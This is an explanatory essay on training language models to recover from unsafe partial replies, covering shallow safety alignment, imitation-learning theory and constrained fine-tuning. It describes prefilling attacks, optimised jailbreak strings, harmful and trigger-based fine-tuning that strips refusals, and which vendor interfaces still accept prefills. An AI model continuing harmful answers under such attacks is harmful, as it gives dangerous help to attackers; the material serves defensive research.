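# Training language models to recover from unsafe states they would not reach on their own

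## Unsafe states, prefixes, and whose text the model is trained on

Recovery training teaches a language model to abandon a harmful answer partway through. After ordinary safety training, a model usually declines harmful requests in its first few words, so it gets almost no practice at this. Developers supply the practice by taking the opening of a harmful answer that a person or another model wrote, placing it where the model's own words would normally go, and training the model on what should follow. It is much less obvious whether the skill carries over to harmful answers that the model starts itself, which depends on how models produce text and whose text they learn from.

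### How a reply grows

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything in front of it:

π(next token | prompt, reply so far)

A sampling procedure picks one token, the system appends it to the reply, and the model runs again on the longer text. Researchers call the rule π the policy and everything to the right of the bar the state. The prefix is the part of the reply that already exists.

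In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, for instructions on breaking into someone's house. Before the reply starts, the state is the request alone, and each token the model writes is added to it. The model's reply opens with "I cannot", and from that state almost any continuation that reads as normal English is a refusal. If the reply had opened with "Step 1:" instead, the request and the model's weights would be the same, but the text would look like the start of a numbered guide, which is usually followed by an instruction. Only a few tokens separate the two states. The model cannot delete tokens in ordinary generation, so to recover it has to write something further that turns away from what is already there.

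The same holds for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer. The prefix may be part of that reasoning, and a model that recovers in time can still give the user a harmless answer.

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call reasoning, finished or not, unsafe once a harmful completion is highly likely to follow. By this definition, a state can be unsafe before the model has written anything harmful, as with "Step 1:". Whether a state is unsafe depends on both the text and the model, because one model may almost always continue from a given prefix to a harmful completion while another nearly always turns back. Successful recovery training makes a model of the first kind behave like the second. Measuring directly whether a prefix is unsafe for a model would require sampling many completions from it, so Zhang and colleagues instead use a separate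 guard model to label the text token by token. These labels only approximate what the model being trained would go on to do.

### Whose text each kind of training uses

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with replies they approve of, and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. For each reply the training procedure minimises

− Σ log π(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the same reply)

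where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. Someone else normally wrote that reply: a human contractor, a stronger model, sometimes an earlier copy of the same model. The "earlier tokens" come from the dataset too, which is easy to overlook. The model learns what to do in states that the dataset's writer passed through, and those may not be the states it reaches when it writes for itself. Qi and colleagues point out that a person writing model answers has no natural reason to begin a harmful one and then refuse, so ordinary datasets hold hardly any examples of recovery.

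Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which a person or a grading model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used form, usually takes its pairs from a fixed collection. The model itself may well have written these replies, but as training changes the model, they gradually become less representative of what it would write.

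In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies during training. A scoring system gives each reply a reward, and the training procedure makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more probable. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Smith and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 replies per prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group average. This trains the model in states it reaches on its own. But if all 16 replies are good refusals, their rewards barely differ, and the procedure discards the prompt. A model that always refuses from the first word therefore learns nothing from such prompts about what to do if it is already fifty words into an unsafe reply.

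Text is on-policy if it was sampled from the current model and off-policy otherwise, even if it came from an older version of the same model. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses off-policy text. Reinforcement learning usually uses text that is on-policy or close to it, since the replies often come from a copy of the model that is only a few updates old. Preference optimisation can fall anywhere between the two.

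### How a model comes to be in an unsafe state

The simplest way for a model to reach an unsafe state is by chance, because sampling is random. A model that opens with a refusal 999 times in 1,000 will open some other way about 1,000 times in a million such requests. Unusual sampling settings make this far more common. When Qi and colleagues varied the settings, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the 330 harmful instructions in their main benchmark.

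A misleading prompt can have the same effect. It may use role-play, disguise the request, or include a string of characters that an attacker has optimised to make a compliant opening likely. Optimised strings brought the harmful share to 36.5% on the same benchmark. Someone else is responsible for the unsafe opening in these cases, but the model still wrote every token of the prefix.

This does not hold when the user writes the first words of the model's reply (prefilling) and the model continues from there. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

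A model can also reach an unsafe state more slowly, through long conversations and tool use. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Its state includes its whole history: its earlier reasoning, its mistakes, and any text its tools have returned, which strangers may have written. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that fix software bugs over as many as 80 turns. They found that as a run goes on, a weaker model's history drifts further from those of the expert it learned from. The only harm in their setting is an unfixed bug, but the drift doesn't seem specific to software.

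Later fine-tuning changes the policy rather than the text, and the model may then often write prefixes that it would almost never have written before. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Even fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of dialogue summaries raised it to 23.4%.

These older figures all show that the routes exist, but they are a poor guide to how often a 2026 model takes any of them.

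### Who can still begin the model's reply

Most recovery training imitates prefilling, and companies now differ sharply on whether to allow it. Anthropic is phasing it out. Claude models up to the 4.5 generation accept a prefill, and all later ones return an error, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* as it stood in early December 2026. Few of the older models remain on Anthropic's own platforms, where the company has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deprecated Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warned in October that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could break on Claude Haiku 5.5, partly because the newer model rejects prefills.

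Some other developers still let the user write the start of the model's reply. Mistral offers this as a way to control the format of an answer, and its documentation gives the example "The Capital of France is". A beta feature in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* also lets the user write the start of the model's reasoning. Huawei Cloud supported prefix completion on its model-hosting service in August 2026, and Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* described an equivalent in 2025 for Qwen, Alibaba's own family of models. OpenAI's interface had no way to continue a reply that the user had begun, according to a commenter in *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum from the time of GPT-4o. These policies don't restrict someone who runs a model with downloadable weights on their own hardware, since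 that person controls the entire text.

Even when prefills are blocked, the model's side of a conversation can contain text the model did not write. Users of Claude may still write earlier replies for the model, as long as the last message is not one of them. The newest Claude models restrict changes to the context around a block of the model's reasoning, but Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes this as protection against distillation, in which people train a rival model on Claude's outputs.

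### Two authors in every training example

A recovery example has two parts: the unsafe prefix and the correction, which is the safe continuation that training imitates or rewards. The two parts can come from different sources. People call a whole dataset or method "off-policy" even though the term may apply to only one part. Each part can come from the model being trained or from outside it, which gives four combinations.

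| | Someone else supplies the correction | The model being trained writes the correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplied prefix** | Safety recovery examples (Qi and colleagues): supervised fine-tuning on a harmful opening followed by a refusal | RECAP (Peng and colleagues): reinforcement learning that starts from another model's flawed reasoning |
| **Self-generated prefix** | On-policy expert corrections (Lauffer and colleagues): a stronger model takes over partway through the weaker model's attempt | Self-ReSET (Zhang and colleagues): reinforcement learning that starts from the model's own unsafe reasoning |

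The on-policy expert corrections come from the work on software bugs; the other three methods are for safety.

The safety recovery examples belong in the top left cell because the refusal that follows each harmful opening is supplied text, even though it came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same model that Qi and colleagues went on to train. The model wrote the refusals in response to the harmful requests alone. The researchers then attached them to harmful openings written by a copy of the model that had lost its safety training through fine-tuning. If the original model had continued from those openings itself, its text would have followed a different distribution and, at the start of training, would quite often have been harmful.

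States called "self-generated" may also differ from those the current model would reach on its own. In on-policy expert corrections, the weaker model generates the history until the expert takes over. Training covers only the expert's turns, and each one after the first follows earlier expert turns, so Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the states are not completely on-policy. Self-ReSET stores unsafe prefixes as the model produces them and discards the oldest when the store is full, because a prefix that was typical of the model hundreds of updates ago may no longer be.

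### Does practice on other people's text help?

Supplied prefixes are popular because a model without safety training readily produces harmful openings, whereas a well-behaved model produces few of its own, and fewer as it improves. The value of much recovery training therefore depends on whether practice on supplied prefixes helps when the model goes wrong by itself.

Training on safety recovery examples may not teach a model to recover from harmful text it writes itself. The examples switch from harmful text to a refusal mid-sentence, and Qi and colleagues themselves describe them as incoherent. A model could learn to react to the abrupt switch, or to a style of writing that is not its own, and would then lack that cue when the harmful text is fluent and its own. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed set of outside prefixes covers only a narrow part of the errors a model can make, and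 that those errors change as training proceeds.

Against this, Peng and colleagues report that RECAP improved safety by an average of 21.0% on jailbreak benchmarks, which consist of prompts built to get round safety training, compared with the same reinforcement learning without the flawed prefixes. They supplied no prefix in those tests, so any unsafe reasoning was the model's own. That is real evidence of carry-over, but it leaves open what carried over. If every harmful answer passes through an unsafe state, then

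P(harmful answer) = P(reaching an unsafe state) × P(failing to recover from it)

A model that reaches an unsafe state on 10% of prompts and fails to recover in 80% of those cases gives harmful answers 8% of the time. Training could halve that rate by making the model reach unsafe states half as often, without changing its ability to recover. Better recovery could produce the same drop, so a score based on final answers can't be used to determine whether recovery improved.

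How much this matters depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is for the model to resist text that other people impose, the developer has to worry about the worst case, because an adversary picks the prefix, can try as many as the interface allows, and needs only one that works. Training on supplied prefixes at least gives the model practice with that situation. Another goal is for the model to repair its own slips. Nobody picks those prefixes. They occur as often as the model's own probabilities produce them, and a developer who wants to know how well the model copes has to find some first. Jailbreak prompts share features of both cases, since an adversary chooses the prompt but the model writes the prefix. A company that rejects prefills has already dealt with part of the first goal by other means, while one that publishes its weights has not. Both still have to deal with the second.

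## What imitation learning theory says about states missing from the training data

Robotics researchers encountered the problem of missing states long before chatbots existed. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of the expert's actions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats every recorded moment as a separate training example, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is also behaviour cloning, with prefixes as the states and tokens as the actions.

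Recordings of a good driver contain almost nothing about getting back from the edge of the road, because a good driver keeps to the middle. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes a controller for a racing game that learned from a person's steering and then kept leaving the track. A small steering error took the car to a place where the screen looked unlike the recordings, and there the next error was more likely. This is called covariate shift, which means that the states a policy reaches in use differ from those in its training data, although the right action in each state is still the same. The usual explanations for poor performance didn't fit, because a simple linear model could predict the person's steering well, its errors on held-out recordings were close to those on the training data, and adding recordings did not help.

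### How one error becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much harm this can do. They considered a task of T steps, each scored from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). The learner's error rate, ε, is the share of the expert's states in which it picks a different action from the expert. If errors had no effect on later states, the learner would make about Tε of them.

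The worst case follows from a short argument. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and write ε₁, ε₂ and so on for the error rate at each step, so that they add up to Tε. Until its first mistake the learner is where the expert would be, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε at that step. From then on the training data put no limit on what the learner does, and it may pay 1 at every remaining step. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

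extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂(T − 1) + … + ε_T ≤ T × Tε = T²ε

If errors are equally likely at every step, the sum in the middle is about half of T²ε. It still grows with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long can have a total loss a hundred times as large at the same error rate.

Some tasks are this bad. Vodrahalli's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* (2017) describe a game with two buttons, 0 and 1. Each round shows a picture of a 0 or a 1, and the right button depends on both the picture and the right answer to the previous round. In place of that answer, the learner has only its own previous press. After one wrong press, the rule it learned gives the wrong answer every round until a second mistake cancels the first. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) quotes a formula for the expected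 number of mistakes in sequences of this kind. For 500 rounds and an error rate of 0.001, the formula gives about 92 mistakes, compared with 0.5 if errors were independent.

### A reply with two kinds of state

A toy model of a chatbot's reply shows how much recovery matters. Every token is either safe or unsafe, and the reply starts safe. At each token, a safe reply becomes unsafe with probability 0.001, and an unsafe reply becomes safe again with probability r.

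If r is 0, the chance that token number t is unsafe is 1 − 0.999^t. A 500-token reply then contains about 107 unsafe tokens on average, but 61% of replies contain none and the other 39% average about 270.

If r is 0.1, a visit to the unsafe state lasts ten tokens on average. The chance that a given token is unsafe soon settles at

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%

and the total is about 5. Slips are as likely as before at every safe token. To get from 107 to 5 without any recovery, the developer would have to make slips about 25 times rarer. The gap also widens with length. In a reply of 1,000 tokens the average is about 368 without recovery and 10 with it, so doubling the length more than triples the first figure and only doubles the second.

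In real replies the probabilities aren't constant, and a model may be much less likely to turn back fifty words into a harmful answer than two words in. Bagnell advises reading T as the length of time over which one mistake can spread, which may be much shorter than the task. If the model never recovers, T is the length of the rest of the reply.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

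The obvious remedy is to find the states the learner reaches and ask the expert what to do there. Ross and Bagnell first proposed training a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert in the usual way. It then takes the first action and hands over to the expert, whose response becomes the training data for the second policy. Later policies are trained the same way. Each policy trains on the states it will meet, but a 500-token reply would need 500 policies.

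DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets by with one. Ross and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, while the system records every state it passes through.
3. The expert marks the action they would have taken in each of those states. Nobody carries these actions out.
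4. The new pairs of state and action join all the earlier ones, and a new policy learns from the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the developer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

In early rounds, the expert may also take some of the actions, so that a bad first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states a better policy would never visit.

The guarantee for DAgger depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To see where it comes from, compare two runs. In one, the learner acts for t steps and the expert does the rest. In the other, the expert takes over one step earlier. The only difference is who chose the action at step t. If both would have chosen the same action, the two runs cost the same on average, and if not, they differ by at most u. Moving the handover one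 step at a time, from a run that is all expert to one that is all learner, adds up to

extra cost ≤ u × (expected number of disagreements) = uTε

Here ε is the disagreement rate on the states the learner itself visits, which are the states DAgger trains on. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's policies meets this bound to within an additive constant. The ε in this guarantee is the disagreement rate of the best single policy on all the states collected, so the guarantee is weak if no policy of the chosen kind does well on all of them.

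The guarantee also requires the training procedure to do nearly as well, averaged over the rounds, as the best fixed policy picked with hindsight. Ross and colleagues meet this condition by assuming a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, proved that a learner restricted to single policies from the original class can't guarantee this in general when the loss counts disagreements with the expert. In Bagnell's experience, the method works well anyway.

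The 2011 experiments still show well how the extra states help. In a kart-racing game on a floating track, more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from some distance away and the recordings never showed what to do right next to one. DAgger's player also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert then supplied the action to take in that position, and the player learned to get out.

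DAgger's gain over behaviour cloning was much smaller in the test most like text generation, in which the model read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue. Behaviour cloning got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on the previous guess, and the image of the next letter could correct for a wrong one. A language model has no outside evidence like this in the middle of a reply, although an agent that reads the results of its commands does. On-policy expert corrections for software agents descend from DAgger, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) repeats the T²ε argument for web agents that learn from a stronger model's runs.

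### Why one wrong token can cost so much in safety

The improvement from T²ε to uTε is only as good as u is small. If the expert can get back on course within a fixed number of steps, u is about that number however long the task is. In the two-state example, an expert who leaves the unsafe state with probability 0.1 per token needs ten tokens on average. A learner that copies the expert correctly there, and errs only by slipping, has

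uTε = 10 × 500 × 0.001 = 5

which agrees with the direct calculation. At the other extreme u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

If a user has already read the one step they were missing, a later refusal can't take it back, so a reply doesn't recover the way a car does when it returns to the middle of the road. Counting unsafe tokens hides this difference. Suppose a developer instead scores a whole reply as 1 if any part of it gives real help with a crime, and as 0 otherwise. A single token, such as the last digit of a quantity, can then raise the score from 0 to 1, and even the best expert can't lower it again. So u equals the largest cost a reply can have. Scoring every token after the disclosure as a further cost makes u close to T, with the same effect.

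Because u is a maximum over all states, it doesn't show how much they differ. An expert who takes over after "Step 1:" can still prevent all the harm, because the text so far reveals nothing harmful. One who takes over two paragraphs later may only be able to limit the damage. Recovery training is therefore most useful when it works early, and more useful in a reasoning trace that the user never sees. It is least useful for agents, because an apology doesn't restore a deleted database or recall a sent email.

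### When the practice prefixes come from somewhere else

DAgger needs the learner's own states. Much recovery training uses supplied prefixes instead, and a simple inequality limits how far a result on those prefixes carries over. For any prefix s, let p_own(s) be how often it occurs among the model's own unsafe states, and p_train(s) how often it occurs in the training data. The density ratio is p_own(s) / p_train(s). If C is its largest value over all prefixes, then

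error on the model's own unsafe states ≤ C × error on the training prefixes

This holds because the error in use is a sum over prefixes, with the error at each prefix s weighted by p_own(s). Each weight is at most C times p_train(s), so the sum is at most C times the training error.

Suppose that one kind of failure, such as harmful advice presented as fiction, makes up 1% of the training prefixes but 40% of the model's own failures, a ratio of 40. A model that recovers from every other kind of failure but never from this one has a training error of 1% and an error in use of 40%, the most the bound allows. If the developer raises the share of fictional prefixes to 10%, the largest ratio falls to 4, and a model with a training error of 1% has an error in use of at most 4%. If the training data contains no such prefixes, the ratio is infinite and the training error puts no limit on failures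 of this kind.

The bound is nearly useless when applied to exact token sequences. If the model is 10% more likely than the other writer to produce each token of some 100-token prefix, the ratio for that prefix is 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 14,000. The bound becomes informative only if prefixes can be grouped into kinds that the model treats alike, and nobody can confidently identify those kinds from the data. It is also only an upper limit, so a model that has learned to notice harmful content in general may do as well on fiction as on anything else, however rare fiction was in training. Only measurement can show how much transfers in practice.

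### Putting noise into the expert's demonstrations

Developers can widen the training data off-policy, meaning without running the learner's policy to collect it. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does this by disturbing the expert's commands. For example, while a person steers a robot arm, the system adds random noise to the commands, so the arm keeps going slightly wrong and the person keeps correcting it. The recordings then include small errors and the corrections that follow.

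The noise has to resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make, which nobody knows in advance. DART therefore starts with a guess. It collects some noisy demonstrations, trains a policy on them, and measures how that policy's actions differ from the expert's in the recorded states. The next batch of noise has the same pattern of errors, scaled to the total error expected of the final policy. For losses between 0 and 1, Laskey and colleagues proved that the gap between the loss on the noisy demonstrations and the loss in use is at most

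T × √(½ × KL divergence)

where the KL divergence measures how far the robot's runs lie from the noisy expert's runs, and is zero if the two have the same distribution. Without noise, a deterministic expert gives no chance at all to an action they would never take, so a single such action by the robot makes the divergence infinite. Adding Gaussian noise brings it down.

For a simulated humanoid, DART needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise lowered the expert's score by only 5% during data collection, whereas the half-trained policies that DAgger has to run scored 80% below the expert. With a real robot picking objects out of clutter, DART did 62% better on average than behaviour cloning. Laskey and colleagues note that the noise doesn't help if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data, and that their proof assumes the noise doesn't affect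 how the expert behaves.

Training on a harmful opening followed by a refusal works on the same principle as DART, since it pushes the reply off course and then records the recovery. But the push is far larger than DART's noise, and its size and direction depend on what the other model wrote. DART keeps the noise small to stay near the edge of what the expert would do, where the learner's own errors begin. The closest equivalent for text would be openings that go only slightly wrong, in the ways the model being trained tends to.

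Changing the data may be the only option in some settings. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) covers machines that choose from a continuous range of actions. It starts from a proof that their errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, whatever learning procedure the developer uses, and studies exploratory data collection as one way to limit this growth.

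### Three regimes

How much of this a developer needs depends on the problem. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies problems by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert's recordings cover the states the learner reaches.

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | What is enough |
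|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Behaviour cloning with plenty of data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely, so C is finite | Recordings plus a simulator |
| Hard | No | No, so C is infinite | An expert who can answer questions about the learner's states |

In the Goldilocks regime, behaviour cloning falls short of the expert by at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. If T is 500, u is 10 and C is 40, TCuε is 200,000ε and T²ε is 250,000ε, so the poor coverage reflected in C cancels most of the benefit of a small u. Spencer and colleagues showed that a developer can reduce the gap to order Tε without further queries to the expert, by running the learner in a simulator and correcting the training loss for the states it visits. A model that only generates text needs no separate simulator, because each new state is the previous text plus one token, but this no longer holds when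 users or tools also add text.

Their leading example is a self-driving car that learns to brake from recordings. In the recordings, the best predictor of braking is having braked a moment earlier, so the car learns to rely on that. If it then brakes by mistake, having braked leads it to keep braking. Similarly, a language model that has begun answering a harmful request with an opening such as "Step 1:" can continue to comply because it has already started.

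A safety dataset that contains only immediate refusals is in the hard regime, unless the model can represent the ideal writer exactly. Adding recovery examples is an attempt to make C finite, which would move the problem into the Goldilocks regime. Spencer and colleagues found that the popular benchmarks of the time were in the easy regime, where behaviour cloning did very well, so success on them is weak evidence about the harder cases.

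### The case that plain imitation is enough

The bound T²ε takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how small the error gets with n recordings, and reached a much more favourable answer. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same sum of −log π over the tokens that language models minimise in fine-tuning. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that

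extra cost ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total cost that one run can have and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with. T doesn't appear.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. Minimising the logarithmic loss finds the policy that makes the recorded runs most probable, which limits the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. That chance is the same whichever one is acting, because they are in the same states until they first disagree. The error measured on the expert's runs therefore applies to the learner's runs with no extra factor of T.

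This is consistent with the older bound. If learner and expert disagree somewhere in a share q of runs, the per-step error rate ε can be as low as q/T, and the older bound of T²ε is then only Tq. The older analysis combined worst-case compounding with an estimate of ε that didn't shrink as runs got longer.

The result has several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy.
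- The total cost of a run must stay bounded as runs get longer. If every step can cost 1, R equals T and the extra cost grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T².
- One set of parameters must serve all the steps, so that log |Π| doesn't grow with T. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, satisfy this.
- The expert must be deterministic for the error to fall as 1/n. With a random expert it falls as 1/√n, still without T if R is bounded.

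Under these conditions, no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better across all classes of policies. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance was no worse in runs of 500 steps than in runs of 50. But errors grew with length when a small transformer completed strings of brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the strings got longer, and a rough measure of complexity based on the network's weights supports this explanation.

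More recent work with language models supports the main claim. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained an expert model with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, then taught a fresh copy of the original model to imitate it. The copy matched the expert after supervised fine-tuning on the expert's answers. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the expert's probabilities serve as feedback, was neither better nor faster.

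### Which assumptions fail for language models

This result is of limited use for recovery mainly because it doesn't cover what the learner does after leaving the expert's path. Foster and colleagues' guarantee relies on departures being rare and assumes the worst outcome after each one. But a user who supplies the first fifty tokens of a harmful answer makes a departure certain. Optimised prompts, unusual sampling settings and later fine-tuning also make the states that occur in use differ from those in the training data.

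A language model also can't always represent its expert, which may be a human writer or a much larger model. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that error can then grow with length again. In their worst cases, some model in the class is close to the expert, but training with the logarithmic loss finds one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor that grows with T. They proved that any method that adds up a loss per token has this problem, including the interactive ones. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), on tasks where the learner sees less than the expert, likewise suggest that the growth comes more from the learner's inability to represent the expert than from a shortage of data.

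Zhang, Gai and their co-authors agree about the cause but think distance from the expert is the wrong measure. A student can score well even when its distribution is far from the expert's, and they give conditions under which on-policy feedback achieves this. The advantage of on-policy feedback can appear even when the whole reply counts as a single step, so it can't come from compounding errors. This distinction matters for safety because a developer wants the model to stop a harmful answer and cares little whether it uses the expert's words.

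Foster and colleagues give an example in which learning to recover from a mistake is much easier than learning to avoid it. The task has two steps. The expert's behaviour at the first step is so complicated that imitating it takes a huge number of recordings, while correcting a mistake at the second step is simple. A learner with only the recordings has to master the first step. DAgger can learn the first step only partly and then learn the correction by asking the expert a few questions. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but it resembles the position of a developer who can't anticipate every misleading prompt.

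All these results also assume that the expert is worth copying. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert who acts at random with probability η at each step, and a learner meant to perform as well as the expert would without the noise. If the learner has only recordings of the expert, the number of runs it needs grows roughly as 1/(1 − η)^T, where T is the number of steps in a run. This is one over the probability that a run contains no random step. For 500 steps, the factor is about 150 if η is 1% and more than 100 billion if η is 5%. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert what to do in states the learner itself reaches, the number grows only as T². On school mathematics problems with a deliberately erratic teacher, the paper's on-policy method clearly beat supervised fine-tuning.

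The noisy expert is still right most of the time in every state, but a safety expert may not be. Llama-2-7B-Chat is a good expert when it answers from the first token, but in the prefilling tests it often continued a harmful answer that had already been started. A developer who ran DAgger with this model as the expert would record many of those continuations as correct answers. The bound uTε would still hold, because it only compares the learner with the expert. But u would be large, since an expert that often continues the harmful answer can't limit the harm from the learner's mistake.

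## Why ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses almost every harmful request when it writes the whole reply itself, but it answers many of the same requests when someone else writes the first few words of the reply. Qi and colleagues attribute this to shallow safety alignment, their term for safety training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. Their 2024 measurements used models that are now old, but most later work on the problem still builds on those measurements.

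### Measuring how deep the training goes

Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, the version that had learned to predict text but had not yet gone through training as an assistant. Both models read the same harmful request and the same first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer. Each then gives a probability for every possible token at position k, and the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is

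KL at position k = Σ π_chat(token) × log( π_chat(token) / π_base(token) )

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If it is zero, training has left the prediction at that point unchanged.

A copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused wrote the harmful answers, one for each of 330 requests. For both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the divergence between the chat and base models was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. The low values mean that, well into a harmful answer, the chat model continues much as the base model would. The high values are harder to interpret, because training as an assistant also changes tone and formatting.

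A base model also looks much safer when its replies are forced to begin with a refusal, even though its weights are unchanged. Without a forced opening, base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The share fell to 16.4% when its replies had to begin with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening reduced base Gemma-7B's share from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who write that they can't help seldom go on to help, so a model that has learned to predict text will usually continue a refusal once it has begun. A developer can therefore get most of the measured safety by training the model to begin with an apology. The chat models fit this pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

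The reverse test supplies the start of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate was 42.1% with five supplied tokens, 51.5% with ten, and 57.0% with forty, so the first few tokens had most of the effect. Even after forty tokens, the model avoided a harmful answer in 43% of cases. Measuring how much of that remaining safety came from training would require running the base model on the same prefixes.

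### Fine-tuning undoes the opening first

Six steps of harmful fine-tuning removed the safety protections of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Most of the damage came between the second and fourth steps, when the share of harmful answers rose from 22.4% to 76.4%. Qi and colleagues examined each token position separately and found that the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, because the chat model gave a compliant opening a very low probability. The model's predictions also changed most at those tokens. Fine-tuning needed to change its predictions much less for the rest of a harmful answer.

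If the opening matters this much, holding it in place should protect the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the usual fine-tuning gradient at each position t by a weight:

w_t = 2σ( β_t × log( π_original(token) / π_current(token) ) )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and the two probabilities come from the model before fine-tuning and the current model. At the start they are equal and the weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes the token more probable, the weight falls towards zero, and a larger β_t makes it fall faster. β_t is set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 from the sixth onwards. When a token becomes ten times as probable as it was, its weight is about 0.02 at the second to fifth positions but still 0.89 later in the reply, so the model can learn new content almost freely while the openings of its replies barely change.

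| Fine-tuning data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples that present the model as absolutely obedient | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful examples tied to a trigger, tested with the trigger | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
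| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The constraint did little harm to performance on the summaries and database queries. In mathematics, the model got 37.4% of answers right with the constraint, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the constraint only preserves shallow protection and doesn't deepen it, and it only works if the person doing the fine-tuning chooses to use it. A company can impose it when fine-tuning its model on customers' behalf, but not on people who fine-tune published weights themselves.

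According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), fine-tuning can also get round defences that act only on the first response tokens. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) protect particular tokens instead of positions. They looked for the tokens that safety training makes more probable across whole replies to harmful requests. The top ten for Qwen2.5-7B included "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma. Raising the probability of the top 50 throughout a reply cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas doing the same for 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Their fine-tuning method keeps the probabilities of these safety tokens close to their original values at every position. Across several models and tasks, the attack success rate with this method was 5.75% to 9.27% on one benchmark, but 13.5% to 29.5% on another.

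Researchers still disagree about why harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals, sometimes after as few as 100 examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists several possible causes, including a few unusual examples, overly aggressive training settings and the geometry of the loss. It argues for another, that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests to refusals. Qi and colleagues themselves say that shallowness doesn't explain every vulnerability.

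### Repeats on models from 2025 and 2026

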